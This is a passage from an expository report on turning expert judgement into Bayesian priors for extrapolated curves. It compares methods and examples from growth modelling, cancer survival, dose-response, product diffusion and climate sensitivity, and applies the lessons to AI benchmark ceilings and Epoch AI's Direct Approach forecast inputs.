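Manderson and Goudie (2024), in *Translating predictive distributions into informative priors*, compare whole distributions. The analyst first fits a smooth curve to the expert's quantiles at each level of compute, and this becomes the target. The mismatch is the average squared gap between cumulative probabilities:

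D(λ) = (1/R) · Σᵣ ∫ (P(y | λ, xᵣ) − T(y | xᵣ))² dT(y | xᵣ)

λ stands for the prior settings and R for the number of levels of compute xᵣ. T is the target probability of a result no higher than y, and P is the probability that the prior gives. A second version divides each squared gap by T(1 − T), which puts more weight on the tails. A gap of one percentage point then counts about 25 times as much where the target probability is 1% as where it is 50%. That could help when an unlikely low ceiling matters to the forecast, although in one of their examples the calculation was too unstable to use.

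Manderson and Goudie search in two stages. The first tries many settings, partly at random, and concentrates on the promising ones. The second, Bayesian optimisation, fits a fast-to-compute statistical approximation to the mismatches found so far and uses it to choose which settings to test next. This avoids running the full simulation for settings that are almost certainly poor.

Bockting, Radev and Bürkner (2023), in *Simulation-Based Prior Knowledge Elicitation for Parametric Bayesian Models*, accept almost any summary, including quantiles, averages and histograms. The summaries can describe observable results or parameters, so the analyst can ask the same expert about both. They measure the mismatch by the maximum mean discrepancy, which in the version they used is

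MMD² = 2·E|x − y| − E|x − x′| − E|y − y′|

Here x and x′ are simulated values, y and y′ are the expert's values, and E is the average over all pairs. The result is zero if the two sets have the same distribution. For the quantiles in the example above, it falls from 5.8 in round 2 to 0.7 in round 3.

Their program uses gradient descent. It calculates how a small change in each setting would affect the mismatch, then moves every setting slightly in the direction that reduces it. This works with random draws because the program can write the midpoint as μ + τz, where z is a standard normal draw that doesn't depend on the settings. Raising the mean μ by 0.01 then moves every simulated midpoint by 0.01, and raising the standard deviation τ by 0.01 moves it by 0.01z.

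Bockting and colleagues tested the method without human experts. They chose a prior, calculated the answers that a perfect expert with that prior would give, and checked whether the program could recover that prior from them. In their first test, a linear regression with 13 prior settings, the program recovered the prior closely. This is good evidence that the program works when the answers are precise and plentiful. A real expert gives a few rounded answers that may contradict one another. The best evidence for that situation comes from a small experiment on human height.

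### Five students and a growth curve

The height experiment used a model of growth by Preece and Baines (1978):

h(t) = h₁ − 2(h₁ − h\*) / (exp(s₀(t − t\*)) + exp(s₁(t − t\*)))

Here h(t) is height at age t. The curve levels off at adult height h₁, much as a benchmark curve levels off at its highest score. The growth spurt comes at age t\*, when height is h\*. The constant s₀ controls the slow growth of childhood, and s₁ controls how fast the remaining gap to adult height closes after the spurt. So t\* and s₁ act much like the midpoint and slope of an S-curve.

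Hartmann and colleagues asked five doctoral students in computer science with a reasonable knowledge of statistics to give the heights below which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of males would fall at ages 0, 2.5, 10 and 17.5. The program used each student's 20 answers to fit 12 prior settings, two for each of the five growth parameters and two for the scatter of individual heights. For comparison, the students also gave distributions for the parameters directly, after an explanation of the model.

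The table shows the range of the five students' prior means next to the values Preece and Baines had found by fitting the model to real growth data.

| | Fit to real data | Questions about heights | Questions about parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult height h₁ | 174.6 cm | 174.4–191.7 cm | 50.5–176.2 cm |
| Height at the spurt h\* | 162.9 cm | 148.8–162.8 cm | 78.5–129.1 cm |
| Age at the spurt t\* | 14.6 years | 11.3–15.9 years | 6.9–12.9 years |
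| Growth constant s₁ | 1.2 | 1.6–4.5 | 0.5–5.1 |
| Precision α | – | 6.9–17.1 | 1.2–1.5 |

For the height and age at the growth spurt, asking about heights clearly worked better than asking about the parameters directly. One student's direct answers put average adult height at 50.5 cm, about the length of a newborn. All five students said they were more comfortable answering questions about heights and more confident that the resulting prior matched their beliefs.

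Before answering, however, the students had help from a short text that gave typical heights at birth and in adulthood and the usual ages of the growth spurt. Agreement with real growth data is also an indirect test, since a faithful prior should reproduce a student's mistakes too. α is a more relevant measure, and by that measure the match was far from exact. For a bin with an implied probability of 25%, α values of 6.9 to 17.1 correspond to typical errors of 10 to 15 percentage points. The direct method's errors would be nearly 30 points.

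The growth constant s₁ is an exception. For four of the five students, the direct answers came closer to the real value than the estimates from questions about heights, though in two cases only slightly. The choice of ages is probably the reason. With the other parameters at their real-data values, raising s₁ from 1.2 to 3.4 changes the predicted height by only about 0.2 cm at age 10 and 0.7 cm at age 17.5, so answers at those ages provide almost no information about s₁. At 15.6, a year after the spurt, the two predictions are 169.3 and 173.8 cm, so one more question at that age would have been much more informative. The equivalent mistake for a benchmark would be to ask about scores near zero and near the ceiling, but not in between.

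### The same curve without experts

Manderson and Goudie fitted priors for the same growth model but didn't question anyone. They specified the targets themselves, as normal distributions for the heights of both sexes together:

| Age | Mean height | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88 cm | 3.5 cm |
| 8 | 130 cm | 5.5 cm |
| 13 | 160 cm | 8 cm |
| 18 | 172 cm | 9.5 cm |

Manderson and Goudie ran the search 30 times, and no run matched all four targets. The match was worst at age 2. The fitted priors had about the same uncertainty at every age, although the targets were nearly three times as wide at age 18 as at age 2. They concluded that the growth model is too inflexible to match such different spreads. Their prior's assumption that the growth parameters are independent may also have contributed to the mismatch, because correlated errors in several parameters could partly cancel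 at age 2.

A mismatch that persists across many runs can mean that the expert's answers are inconsistent, or that the curve or the type of prior can't represent a sensible opinion. A better search program won't help in either case, so the analyst should show the expert which answers the prior doesn't reproduce and consider a different curve.

Another version of the experiment fitted the priors to a single distribution of heights for everyone aged 2 to 18. The resulting priors had plausible average growth curves but were so wide that they allowed impossible heights. Asking about benchmark scores without stating the compute would lose information in the same way.

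Manderson and Goudie then used the priors to analyse the growth records of 93 children, one child at a time. A flat prior caused the most warnings of computational problems. Priors from the age-specific targets caused fewer warnings than priors from the single distribution, and Hartmann and colleagues' priors caused a moderate number. For one child with uninformative measurements, the estimates depended strongly on the prior.

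Manderson and Goudie also plotted the growth curves implied by the five students' priors and judged all five implausible in both shape and width. They doubted that these priors reflected what the students had said, but couldn't check, because Hartmann and colleagues' paper doesn't include the students' original answers. The low values of α support their doubt. But part of the excess width may come from the way Manderson and Goudie reconstructed the priors. Hartmann and colleagues reported some variances only as upper limits, such as "< 0.1" for one student's s₀, and Manderson and Goudie used these limits as the actual values. This could matter a great deal at young ages. With the real-data values, the model predicts a height of 92 cm at age 2. Raising s₀ from 0.10 to 0.15 lowers that to 20 cm, and raising it to 0.20 makes the height negative.

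### When different priors make the same predictions

Even a perfect match doesn't guarantee that the loop has found the expert's prior, because different priors can imply the same predictions. For example, the earlier forecast for one model's score on Ledger-400 was a normal distribution with a mean of 54% and a standard deviation of 9.4 points. It combined 5 points of uncertainty about the average with 8 points of scatter, but 8 points of uncertainty and 5 of scatter would give the same forecast.

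The two priors give the same forecast distribution, so they can't be told apart until a result arrives. If the model scores 70%, the estimate of the average rises from 54% to 58.5% under the first prior, where most of the surprise is due to scatter, and to 65.5% under the second, where most of it is due to the curve. Asking for more quantiles of the forecast would not separate them.

The analyst can distinguish the two priors by asking instead how far apart two models trained with the same compute would typically score. Any error about the average affects both scores equally, so the difference between them depends only on scatter. The standard deviation of that difference is 11.3 points under the first prior and 7.1 under the second.

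Another remedy is to fix one component of the prior. If a developer has trained several models with the same compute, the analyst can estimate the scatter from their scores and search only for the curve's prior. Manderson and Goudie did this in the height example by fixing the prior for measurement error at around 1 cm, and they recommend it for any model that adds random noise to a curve. In a separate test on regression models, repeated runs with one type of prior reproduced the target very well but returned completely different settings for the noise.

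Their third remedy is to prefer the widest prior among those that fit about equally well. The second stage of their search minimises

log D(λ) − κ · (average of the log standard deviations of the parameters)

where κ sets how much width counts relative to fit. They try several values of κ and look for one that balances the two aims and gives stable results from run to run. This is a sensible precaution for a ceiling that the answers leave open. If an expert has answered only about scores at low compute, a narrow prior around 60% and a narrow prior around 100% may fit equally well, but a wide prior admits that she hasn't expressed a view.

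The rule can go wrong if the analyst also applies it to scatter. In the Ledger-400 example, the widest possible prior for the average has a standard deviation of 9.4 points, which leaves no scatter. A single score of 70% would then move the estimate of the average to 70%. The analyst should therefore settle the scatter first. Which prior is widest also depends on how the analyst writes the model, because the widest prior for the midpoint in operations may not be the widest for its logarithm.

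Manderson and Goudie's example from survival analysis shows that a prior can fit its target well and still contain an unintended assumption. In their model, a fixed share of patients never has the event being studied, such as a relapse, just as a scaling-law model might include a share of benchmark tasks that no AI model ever solves. Their target set this share at 5% and specified the timing of events for the other patients. Every run matched the target closely. But when the search optimized only the match, it always produced a prior under which four patient characteristics had almost no effect on timing, although nothing in the target implied this. Adding a preference for wider priors allowed larger effects, but the resulting prior still varied from run to run.

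*Simulation-based expert prior elicitation* (Bockting, 2026), a doctoral thesis on these methods, recommends fitting the same answers repeatedly from different starting points. If some of the resulting priors look unrealistic to the expert, the analyst needs more information from her. The analyst may need more even if none do. In the survival example, the runs agreed on an effect near zero that the target had not determined.

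The thesis also describes a worse failure of the gradient method. If the answers carry no information about a setting, the program returns its random starting value. An analyst who never asks about high compute could therefore get a prior for the ceiling that looks precise but depends only on that starting value. Running the loop from several starting points would reveal this, as long as the starting values for the ceiling differ.

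Several priors may fit equally well even when nothing has gone wrong. Bockting cites Winkler's view that an expert has a set of equally valid priors rather than a single true one. If the priors give similar forecasts for 2030, the choice between them hardly matters. If they imply different ceilings and the forecast depends on the ceiling, the analyst should report the range or go back to the expert.

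### Priors of no fixed form

In all the examples so far, the analyst chose a family of distributions, such as the normal, and the loop adjusted that family's settings. A normal prior for a ceiling can't have two peaks, even if the expert believes that models will either stall at 80% or reach 95%. Bockting's thesis reports an extension that learns the shape of the whole joint prior. It uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns draws from a simple distribution into draws from a more complicated one through a series of reversible steps. The loop stays the same, but it adjusts the network's weights instead of a few means and standard deviations. Because every step is reversible, the program can also calculate the prior's density, using the Jacobian in the change-of-variables formula.

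This freedom requires more information. In the tests, the program received quantiles of observable results and the correlations between parameters, and few experts could supply those correlations. Bockting accepts that correlations are hard to interpret and proposes to infer them from easier questions in future. For a benchmark curve with three or four parameters, and perhaps a dozen answers from the expert, a fixed family of distributions is probably the better default. If the expert has two scenarios in mind, the analyst can fit a separate prior to each and ask her how likely each scenario is.

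Both methods are also slow for an interview in which the expert should see the consequences of an answer and revise it. According to the thesis, the original gradient method took 30 to 90 minutes per test on ordinary processors, and the version with flows took about 7 to 15 minutes on graphics processors, after considerable tuning. Poor starting values can also make the simulated results grow without limit and stop the search. An S-curve reduces this risk because its scores always lie between zero and the ceiling. The algebraic solution from the expert's median answers also provides good starting values.

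Bockting has released the method as a free Python package, elicito, which can run several fits in parallel and plot the resulting priors. All the published tests she describes used simulated experts, as in 2023. Each run returns one best set of prior settings and doesn't account for imprecision in the expert's answers. Someone who says 54% might have said 52% or 57% on another day, so the analyst should also vary the answers by a few points and see how much the prior changes.

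### Building an imagined dataset

A fitting method can take inputs other than quantiles. PriorWeaver, a tool from 2025, has analysts build an imagined dataset of what they expect to see. For Ledger-400, an analyst could invent 12 future models, place each on a chart of score against compute, and move the points until the chart looked right. They would see at once if the scores rose too abruptly or if all the models lay implausibly close to the curve. The chart would show the trend and the scatter separately, which a forecast for a single model can't do.

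The number of models in an imagined dataset also has to reflect how much real evidence the analyst's opinion is worth, as with the imaginary tasks in a conditional-means prior. If he fitted an S-curve to 120 invented models instead of 12, with the same pattern and scatter, the uncertainty about the curve would shrink by a factor of about three, although he would know nothing more about Ledger-400.

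## How other fields elicit growth rates and ceilings

Analysts in medicine, marketing and climate science also extrapolate curves from early data, and some have used expert judgement for decades. In a few cases, later data now give some idea of how well the methods work.

### Survival after treatment

A cancer trial usually ends while many of its patients are still alive. A health service deciding whether to pay for the drug needs to know how long they will live, so analysts fit a survival curve S(t), the share of patients alive at time t, and extend it past the end of the trial. The curve depends on the hazard, the death rate among patients still alive. In the simplest model, the exponential, the hazard is a constant θ and S(t) = exp(−θt). In a Gompertz model, the hazard rises or falls exponentially. If it falls, the curve levels off at the share of patients who survive long term. That share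 is as hard to estimate from early deaths as a benchmark's ceiling is from early scores.

Models that fit the same trial can make very different predictions for later years. *Structured expert elicitation to inform long-term survival extrapolations using alternative parametric distributions* cites a case in which expected survival was 1.19 years under one model and 11.22 years under another. In an example from *survextrap* (2023), cross-validation hardly distinguished between three models of a treatment's effect, but the widths of their intervals over 20 years clearly differed.

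Analysts have usually fitted several models to the data alone and then asked a clinician which curve looks most realistic. Cooney and White (2023), in *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, object that several curves may look realistic to her, or none. They add her opinion to the fit instead. She gives a distribution for the share of patients alive at a later date t₁, for example a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the analyst calculates

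p(θ | data, opinion) ∝ L(θ) · exp(−½((S(t₁) − μ)/σ)²) · p(θ)

θ stands for all the parameters of the curve, L(θ) is the likelihood of the trial data and p(θ) is a wide prior. The middle term is largest for curves that pass close to the expert's estimate. This method works even if she gives fewer answers than the curve has parameters, because the trial data supply the remaining information.

Suppose a trial records 30 deaths in 150 patient-years. An exponential curve fitted to these data gives a death rate of 0.20 a year and five-year survival of 37%. An expert expects five-year survival of 55%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Including her opinion lowers the best-fitting rate to 0.14 and raises five-year survival to 49%. But at that rate, the trial should have had about 21 deaths, not 30. Because the exponential curve has only one parameter, it can't match her estimate without fitting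 the early deaths worse, but a curve with a falling death rate could match both.

### What happened to the leukaemia forecast

Cooney and White's main example is ELIANA, a trial of tisagenlecleucel, which treats childhood leukaemia with the patient's own genetically modified immune cells. In *Integrating expert opinion with clinical trial data to extrapolate long-term survival* (2019), Cope, Ayers and colleagues had questioned seven specialists when the trial had only 1.5 years of results. For each of years 2 to 5, each specialist gave a range they were 99% sure contained the true survival rate, and then a most likely value. The specialists later met in an anonymous web chat, where they saw everyone's estimates and the Weibull and Gompertz curves fitted to the trial data. The two curves fitted about equally well, but the specialists unanimously preferred the Gompertz.

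With their estimates included, the Gompertz curve predicted survival of 67.5% at two years and 54.9% at five. The trial later found 66% at two years, and Novartis (2022), the drug's maker, reported 55% at five. CancerNetwork's *Tisagenlecleucel Shows Durable Efficacy in Pediatric/Young Adult ALL* reports that the full analysis of July 2026 put five-year survival at 55.0% if patients are no longer counted after a later stem-cell transplant, and 62.4% if they are kept in. Survival rates, like benchmark scores, therefore depend on a convention.

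Mikkola and colleagues say that analysts seldom use elicitation partly because it lacks convincing success stories. This case looks like one, but it is weaker evidence than the match suggests. The 95% interval for five years ran from 24.5% to 80.5%, so most outcomes would have fallen inside it. Adding the specialists' estimates also narrowed the Gompertz curve's intervals but hardly moved its central prediction.

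Their choice of curve may have mattered more than their numbers. If the average death rate of the first two years had continued, five-year survival would have been 37%. The Gompertz prediction implied that the yearly death rate among surviving patients would fall from about 18% to 7%. Whether to expect such a fall depends on whether the treatment cures people, and a specialist can judge that better than a statistician.

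Cooney and White repeated the analysis with longer follow-up and the specialists' estimates for years 4 and 5. They compared eight models by the deviance information criterion, which is similar to the AIC (lower is better). The exponential model scored best on the data alone. When the estimates were included, the log-logistic, log-normal and Gompertz models, which all allow the death rate to fall, scored better than the exponential. But all eight scores were within 3 points of each other, so the ranking is weak evidence for any one curve. The specialists had also seen the trial's early results before they gave their estimates, so the analysis counts some of the data twice.

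The two teams also combined the specialists' judgements differently. Cooney and White averaged the distributions before fitting the model, whereas Cope and colleagues fitted the model separately for each specialist and averaged the results. Averaging first lets new data shift weight towards the experts whose estimates fit them better, while averaging afterwards with fixed weights leaves every expert with the same influence, however wrong she turns out to be. Multiplying the distributions instead of averaging them, with weights that add up to 1, gives the same answer in either order. When two experts disagree about a benchmark's ceiling, averaging first seems better because later scores can then favour one of them.

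An expert's opinion can also make a forecast worse. In Cooney and White's simulations, when the fitted curve had the right form, an opinion generally helped if it was within 25% of the true survival rate (30% to 50% for a true rate of 40%). When they fitted a log-normal curve to data from a Weibull model, an estimate 40% too low still helped. Analysts who doubt the form of their curve therefore have more reason to ask an expert.

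The best-documented weakness of these exercises is that experts misunderstand what they are shown or asked. Cope and colleagues suspect that some specialists gave too much weight to the flat end of the trial's survival curve, which was based on very few patients. They cite a study in which only 11% of clinicians could interpret such curves. Two of their seven specialists gave about 50% as the lowest plausible five-year survival, probably because they misunderstood what the limit meant.

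Formal elicitation is still uncommon even here. Forsyth, Uttley and colleagues (2025) reviewed its use for long-term survival and found six published studies, plus four examples among 35 recent cancer appraisals by NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to fund. Analysts mostly used the experts' numbers as a rough check on curves fitted without them. Forsyth and colleagues judged current methods and reporting "not fit for purpose".

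*Technical Support Document 26* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025), guidance funded by NICE, recommends asking experts for probability distributions instead of asking them to approve ready-made curves. It also includes scenario tests, such as comparing an expert's answer with the survival that a constant death rate would produce. Ren, Forsyth and colleagues tried this approach with five lung-cancer specialists and found it feasible, but did not test its accuracy (*Informing Overall Survival Extrapolation in Health Technology Assessment Using Structured Expert Elicitation*).

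### Treatments that act after a delay

Drugs that work through the immune system may take months to affect survival. In CheckMate 017, a lung-cancer trial, the survival curves of the treated and control groups coincided for about three months and then separated. A prior for a single, immediate effect can't describe this pattern.

Salsbury, Oakley and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance methods for designing a clinical trial with a delayed treatment effect*, break the problem into four questions:

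1. How likely is it that the two survival curves ever separate?
2. If they separate, how likely is a delay beforehand?
3. If there is a delay, how long is it?
4. Once the drug works, what is the hazard ratio, meaning the treated group's death rate divided by the control group's?

In a hypothetical example, an expert gives a 90% chance that the treatment has an effect and a 70% chance that any effect is delayed. Her quartiles are 3, 4 and 5 months for the delay and 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 for the hazard ratio. The analyst fits a gamma distribution to each set of quartiles and reads the fitted values back to her (3.03, 3.95 and 5.05 months, and 0.54, 0.61 and 0.69). The resulting prior gives a 10% chance of no effect, 27% of an immediate effect and 63% of a delayed one. The control group's survival curve comes from three earlier trials of the same standard drug, so no expert has to estimate it.

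The delay matters a good deal. With the control curve in the example, median survival without the new drug is about 10 months. A hazard ratio of 0.6 raises it to 15.2 months if the drug works at once, but only to 13.5 if the drug takes four months to start working. Salsbury and colleagues simulated trials from the prior to find the probability of success. Calculations that fixed the delay and the hazard ratio at single values and assumed the drug worked greatly underestimated how many patients the trial would need.

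Salsbury and colleagues report that experts prefer to judge hazard ratios rather than observable quantities such as median survival on the new drug. This qualifies the usual advice to ask about observable quantities. Doctors regularly read hazard ratios in trial reports, so the parameter is familiar to them.

When every model scores zero on a benchmark, the analyst can similarly ask whether scores will ever rise with the methods the expert has in mind, how much compute that would take, and how steeply scores would then climb. If the analyst asks only for a midpoint and a slope, the expert cannot express a 10% chance that scores never rise.

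### The maximum effect of a drug

Drug developers choose doses by fitting a curve known as the Emax model:

effect = E₀ + Emax · d^h / (ED50^h + d^h)

Here d is the dose, E₀ is the response to a placebo, and Emax is the largest improvement over placebo that the drug can produce. ED50 is the dose that produces half of that improvement, and h sets the steepness. Plotted against the base-10 logarithm of the dose, the improvement follows the same S-curve used for benchmark scores. Emax is the ceiling, the logarithm of ED50 is the midpoint, and the slope k is h times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3h.

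Suppose a pharmacologist predicts an ED50 of 10 mg from laboratory work, and a clinician expects a 40 mg dose to improve symptoms by 8 points more than a placebo. If h is 1, the maximum effect is 8 × (10 + 40)/40 = 10 points. But if the ED50 is really 100 mg, the same expected improvement implies a maximum of 28 points. The expected effect of a dose too low to approach the maximum gives little information about that maximum unless the ED50 is known well.

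Thomas, Sweeney and Somayaji (2014), in *Meta-analysis of Clinical Dose–Response in a Large Drug Development Portfolio*, collected one company's dose-response studies from 1998 to 2009. The Emax model described every compound but one well, and h was close to 1 for most of them. For 90% of compounds, the potency predicted before the first dose-ranging study was within a factor of ten of the final estimate. An analyst can use these findings to set a prior for h concentrated near 1 and a 90% interval for the ED50 from a tenth of the predicted value to ten times it. These priors are subject to selection bias because the study covered only compounds that had shown some clinical benefit. It can't be used to estimate the chance that a new compound has none.

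For a parameter that neither experts nor past programmes can settle, Bornkamp's functional uniform prior spreads probability evenly over the shapes of the curve. With one parameter θ and a curve f(x, θ), the prior density is

p(θ) ∝ √( ∫ (∂f/∂θ)² dx )

The derivative measures how much the curve moves when θ changes slightly. The prior density is high where the curve moves a lot and low where it hardly changes. For the earlier curve exp(−θx), a flat prior on θ gave an 86% chance that the curve loses more than half its height by x = 1. Bornkamp's rule reduces that chance to about 20%.

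With several parameters, the rule replaces the integral with the determinant of a matrix of such integrals. For an S-curve with an unknown ceiling, slope and midpoint, this makes the prior density proportional to the square of the ceiling, whatever range of compute the analyst considers. Raising the ceiling widens the vertical gaps between curves with different slopes and midpoints, so there are more distinguishable curves with high ceilings than with low ones. If the ceiling can lie anywhere from 0 to 100%, the prior gives a 49% chance that it is above 80% (compared with 20% under a flat prior on the ceiling) and a 12.5% chance that it is below 50% (compared with 50%). An analyst who knows nothing about a benchmark may be content with either prior, but should know that Bornkamp's favours high ceilings.

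### Sales of new products

Marketing analysts use the Bass model, which dates from 1969, to forecast how many people will adopt a new product:

new adopters per year = (p + q · N/m) · (m − N)

N is the number of people who have adopted so far, and m is the ceiling, the number who will eventually adopt. The coefficient p describes adoption that doesn't depend on other buyers, and q describes imitation, which grows with the share of the market that already owns the product.

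Few managers have an opinion about q. Mahajan and Sharma (1986) therefore proposed asking them for the size of the eventual market, the date of peak sales and the level of sales at the peak. Two formulas connect these answers to the coefficients:

years to peak = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

peak sales per year = m(p + q)² / (4q)

Analysts can also borrow p and q from past products. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-Analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, collected 213 sets of estimates from 15 articles and found averages of 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. With these values, sales peak after 6.2 years, when 46% of the eventual market has bought the product, and yearly sales at the peak equal 11% of that market. If a manager's product is typical, her forecast of peak sales of 1.1 million a year implies a market of about 10 million. If she has separately estimated 20 million, the analyst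 should ask her why she expects the product to spread more slowly than most.

But products vary widely around these averages, especially in q. *New Models from Old* (Lenk and Rao, 1990) uses a hierarchical model, in which the spread among past products determines how uncertain the prior for a new product should be. Data on the new product's early sales then gradually replace the prior.

Ceilings estimated from early sales alone can be badly misleading. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, noticed that the fitted market size was often close to the number of people who had already adopted when the data ended. They refitted the Bass model to 12 innovations as more data came in. On average, when observed adoption rose 10%, the estimated market size rose roughly 5% and q fell roughly 10%.

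The same thing happened with simulated sales that followed the Bass model exactly, so a wrong model was not the cause. The short, noisy series contained too little information to fit all three parameters. Under conditions typical of marketing data, the estimated market could be 20% too small and q 30% too large. A bias of that size would turn a true benchmark ceiling of 90% into an estimate of 72% and make the fitted curve too steep. The size may well differ for benchmarks, but fitting a ceiling to a few early scores is a similar situation. Later measurements soon exceeded the single S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons, which is consistent with this bias.

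Priors taken from earlier studies can also have this bias. If many of the 213 published estimates came from short series, their average q is probably too high. An analyst who collects slopes from earlier benchmarks should prefer curves that have already flattened, or refit all the curves with the same prior on the ceiling.

### Climate sensitivity and flat priors

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. It plays the part of a ceiling, because the oceans delay the warming by many decades and the records to date cover only its early part. A simple model gives the sensitivity S in degrees as

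S = 3.7 / λ

Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.7 extra watts per square metre, and λ is the extra heat the planet sheds for each degree of warming. Researchers can ask experts about S directly, as Morgan and Keith (1995) did in interviews with 16 climate scientists. For many published estimates, researchers instead started from a flat prior on S, often with an upper limit between 10 and 20 degrees, hoping that the data would determine the result.

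Forster and Gregory (2006) estimated from satellite measurements that λ was about 2.3, with a standard error of 0.7. A flat prior on λ gives a 95% interval of 1.0 to 4.1 degrees for the sensitivity, S. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported the result in 2007, it used a flat prior on S from 0 to 18.5 degrees, which gave an interval of 1.2 to 14.2 degrees. From the same measurements, the probability of a sensitivity above 6 degrees is under 1% with the flat prior on λ and about 13% with the flat prior on S.

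This happens because sensitivity is inversely proportional to λ. All sensitivities from 6 to 18.5 degrees correspond to values of λ between 0.2 and 0.6, which are barely distinguishable by measurement. The flat prior on S puts two thirds of its probability in that range of sensitivities before any data come in, and some of it remains after the data are included. Raising the prior's upper limit from 18.5 to 100 degrees would also increase the posterior probability of a sensitivity above 6 degrees from 13% to 32%, without any new evidence about the climate.

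Frame and colleagues (2005), in *Constraining climate forecasts*, recognised that results depended heavily on the prior. They recommended a flat prior on the quantity being forecast, so that the analyst's assumptions would not favour any value of it. The rule is clear, but a researcher forecasting S and another forecasting λ would have to start from contradictory beliefs about the same climate system.

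Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *On the generation and interpretation of probabilistic estimates of climate sensitivity*, rejected the flat prior on S. Before seeing the data, few scientists would have claimed that a sensitivity above 6 degrees was more likely than one below it. When Annan and Hargreaves used priors closer to what scientists had believed, including one based on expert opinion, the upper 95% limit fell to around 4 degrees. These priors may count the temperature record twice, since experts who already know it may have used it to form their opinions. Their approach is still better, because other scientists can examine and dispute a stated belief, whereas a flat prior on S builds in a strong assumption about extreme warming that its users did not intend.

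The same reciprocal appears in survival models, where median survival is ln 2 divided by the death rate. Cooney and White (2023), in *Incorporating Expert Opinion on Observable Quantities into Statistical Models*, consider a flat prior on that rate between 0.001 and 10. If time is in years, the prior gives a 50% chance that median survival is under about seven weeks and only a 7% chance that it exceeds a year. They instead make median survival the parameter, give it a flat prior, and multiply that prior by the expert's opinion about median survival, so that the flat prior adds nothing to the expert's opinion.

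AI forecasters face the same choice with growth rates. An analyst could describe a flat prior as uninformative whether it is on the doubling time of a time horizon or on the number of doublings per year. Over a range of 2 to 24 months per doubling, the first prior gives a 55% chance that the doubling time is longer than a year, and the second gives 9%.

### What carries over to benchmark curves

An analyst can use Cooney and White's extra term for AI scaling curves with almost no change, replacing S(t₁) with the score that the curve predicts at, say, 10^28 operations, and μ and σ with the expert's estimate of that score and her uncertainty about it. Existing scores then determine most of the slope, and her answer mainly informs the ceiling. The analyst should also compare the fit to the early scores with and without her answer. If her answer makes the fit much worse, the curve is probably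 too rigid to match both, as the exponential model was for the 30 deaths.

Analysts in these fields also look for limits that don't depend on the fitted curve. Survival analysts can use population death rates, because patients seldom outlive healthy people of the same age. Marketing analysts can count households. The equivalent for a benchmark is to check it for faulty tasks.

Marketing analysts could draw on 213 sets of estimates, many of them for finished product launches, and drug developers could draw on years of dose-response studies. Benchmark forecasters have far fewer curves that have visibly flattened. In this respect, the ceiling of a hard benchmark resembles climate sensitivity. There is only one Earth, so nobody can build a prior from the sensitivities of similar planets, and the choice of prior has been disputed for years. When existing scores leave the ceiling uncertain, a forecaster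 should therefore show the results under several defensible priors.

AI developers can improve a benchmark score by training on the test task, and none of these other fields has a full equivalent. Marketing comes closest, since a company can advertise more when sales disappoint, but AI developers can go much further. In medicine and climate science, measuring the outcome doesn't change it. An expert on survival can reasonably assume that the treatment stays the same throughout the forecast, but an expert on benchmarks needs to know which training recipe to assume.

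## How published AI forecasts set their growth and ceiling parameters

Several published forecasts of advanced AI depend on growth rates and ceilings that the data don't determine. Their creators sometimes polled colleagues but mostly chose the numbers themselves, without the kind of protocol that some medical analysts use. They published most of these numbers, so anyone can work out what the choices imply.

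### Four inputs from internal polls

Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model forecasts when developers will be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. For each year, it compares the effective compute available for the largest training run with the amount that transformative AI would need. The forecast is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still one of the clearest examples of scaling-law priors set by judgment.

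Epoch AI estimates the training compute needed for transformative AI by imagining a judge who reads a text token by token and tries to tell whether a scientist or an AI model wrote it. An ideal judge gains about L − E units of evidence per token, where L is the model's loss and E is the loss floor, so halving the excess loss, L − E, doubles the number of tokens she needs. Human judges need more tokens than an ideal judge, by a multiple called the "slowdown factor". Epoch AI based the required number of tokens on the length of a scientific paper, because AI that could write convincing papers would probably be transformative.

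These four inputs came from internal polls. Each has a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

| Input | Median | Interval | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens a human judge should need | 21,000 | 2,000–222,000 (80%) | 9.96 | 1.84 |
| Slowdown factor | 53.1 | 9.84–290 (70%) | 3.97 | 1.63 |
| Limit on algorithmic progress (powers of ten) | 5.2 | 2.2–12.1 (80%) | 1.65 | 0.656 |
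| Speed of algorithmic progress relative to computer vision | 0.66 | 0.36–1.24 (80%) | −0.41 | 0.488 |

Two quantiles are enough to fix a lognormal. The 85th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.036 standard deviations above its mean, so for the slowdown factor

μ = ln 53.1 = 3.97

σ = (ln 290 − ln 9.84) / (2 × 1.036) = 1.63

The median can be checked against the other two quantiles, because in a lognormal it equals the geometric mean of the 15th and 85th percentiles. Here that mean is 53.4, almost exactly the stated median of 53.1. Raw poll answers would rarely agree so well, so all three figures probably come from a curve already fitted to the poll. They therefore don't show how well a lognormal matched the answers.

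For the limit on algorithmic progress, Epoch AI gives the lognormal parameters μ = 1.65 and σ = 0.656, which determine the median and 80% interval. The median is e^1.65 = 5.2 powers of ten, and the 80% interval is exp(1.65 ± 1.28 × 0.656), or 2.2 to 12.1. At the top of that interval, algorithms could become about a trillion times as efficient as in 2023.

This ceiling hardly affects the median forecast. Computer vision algorithms improved by about 0.4 powers of ten a year. At two thirds of that rate, or 0.27, reaching the limit of 5.2 powers of ten would take about 20 years, and the formula for the limit barely slows progress until the last power of ten. The median date for transformative AI is 2029, long before the limit would be reached, so the ceiling mainly affects the chance of a very late arrival.

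The slowdown factor has a much larger effect. With the model's central exponents, and with model size and data scaled in the best proportion, excess loss falls as compute^(−0.154). Raising the slowdown factor from its 15th percentile to its 85th allows 29 times the excess loss, which lowers the compute requirement by 9.6 powers of ten. Epoch AI regarded its method as giving an upper limit on the requirement, so it moved every value two sevenths of the way towards 10^25 operations on a logarithmic scale. For example, a requirement of 10^32 became 10^30. This adjustment reduces the difference to 6.8 powers of ten.

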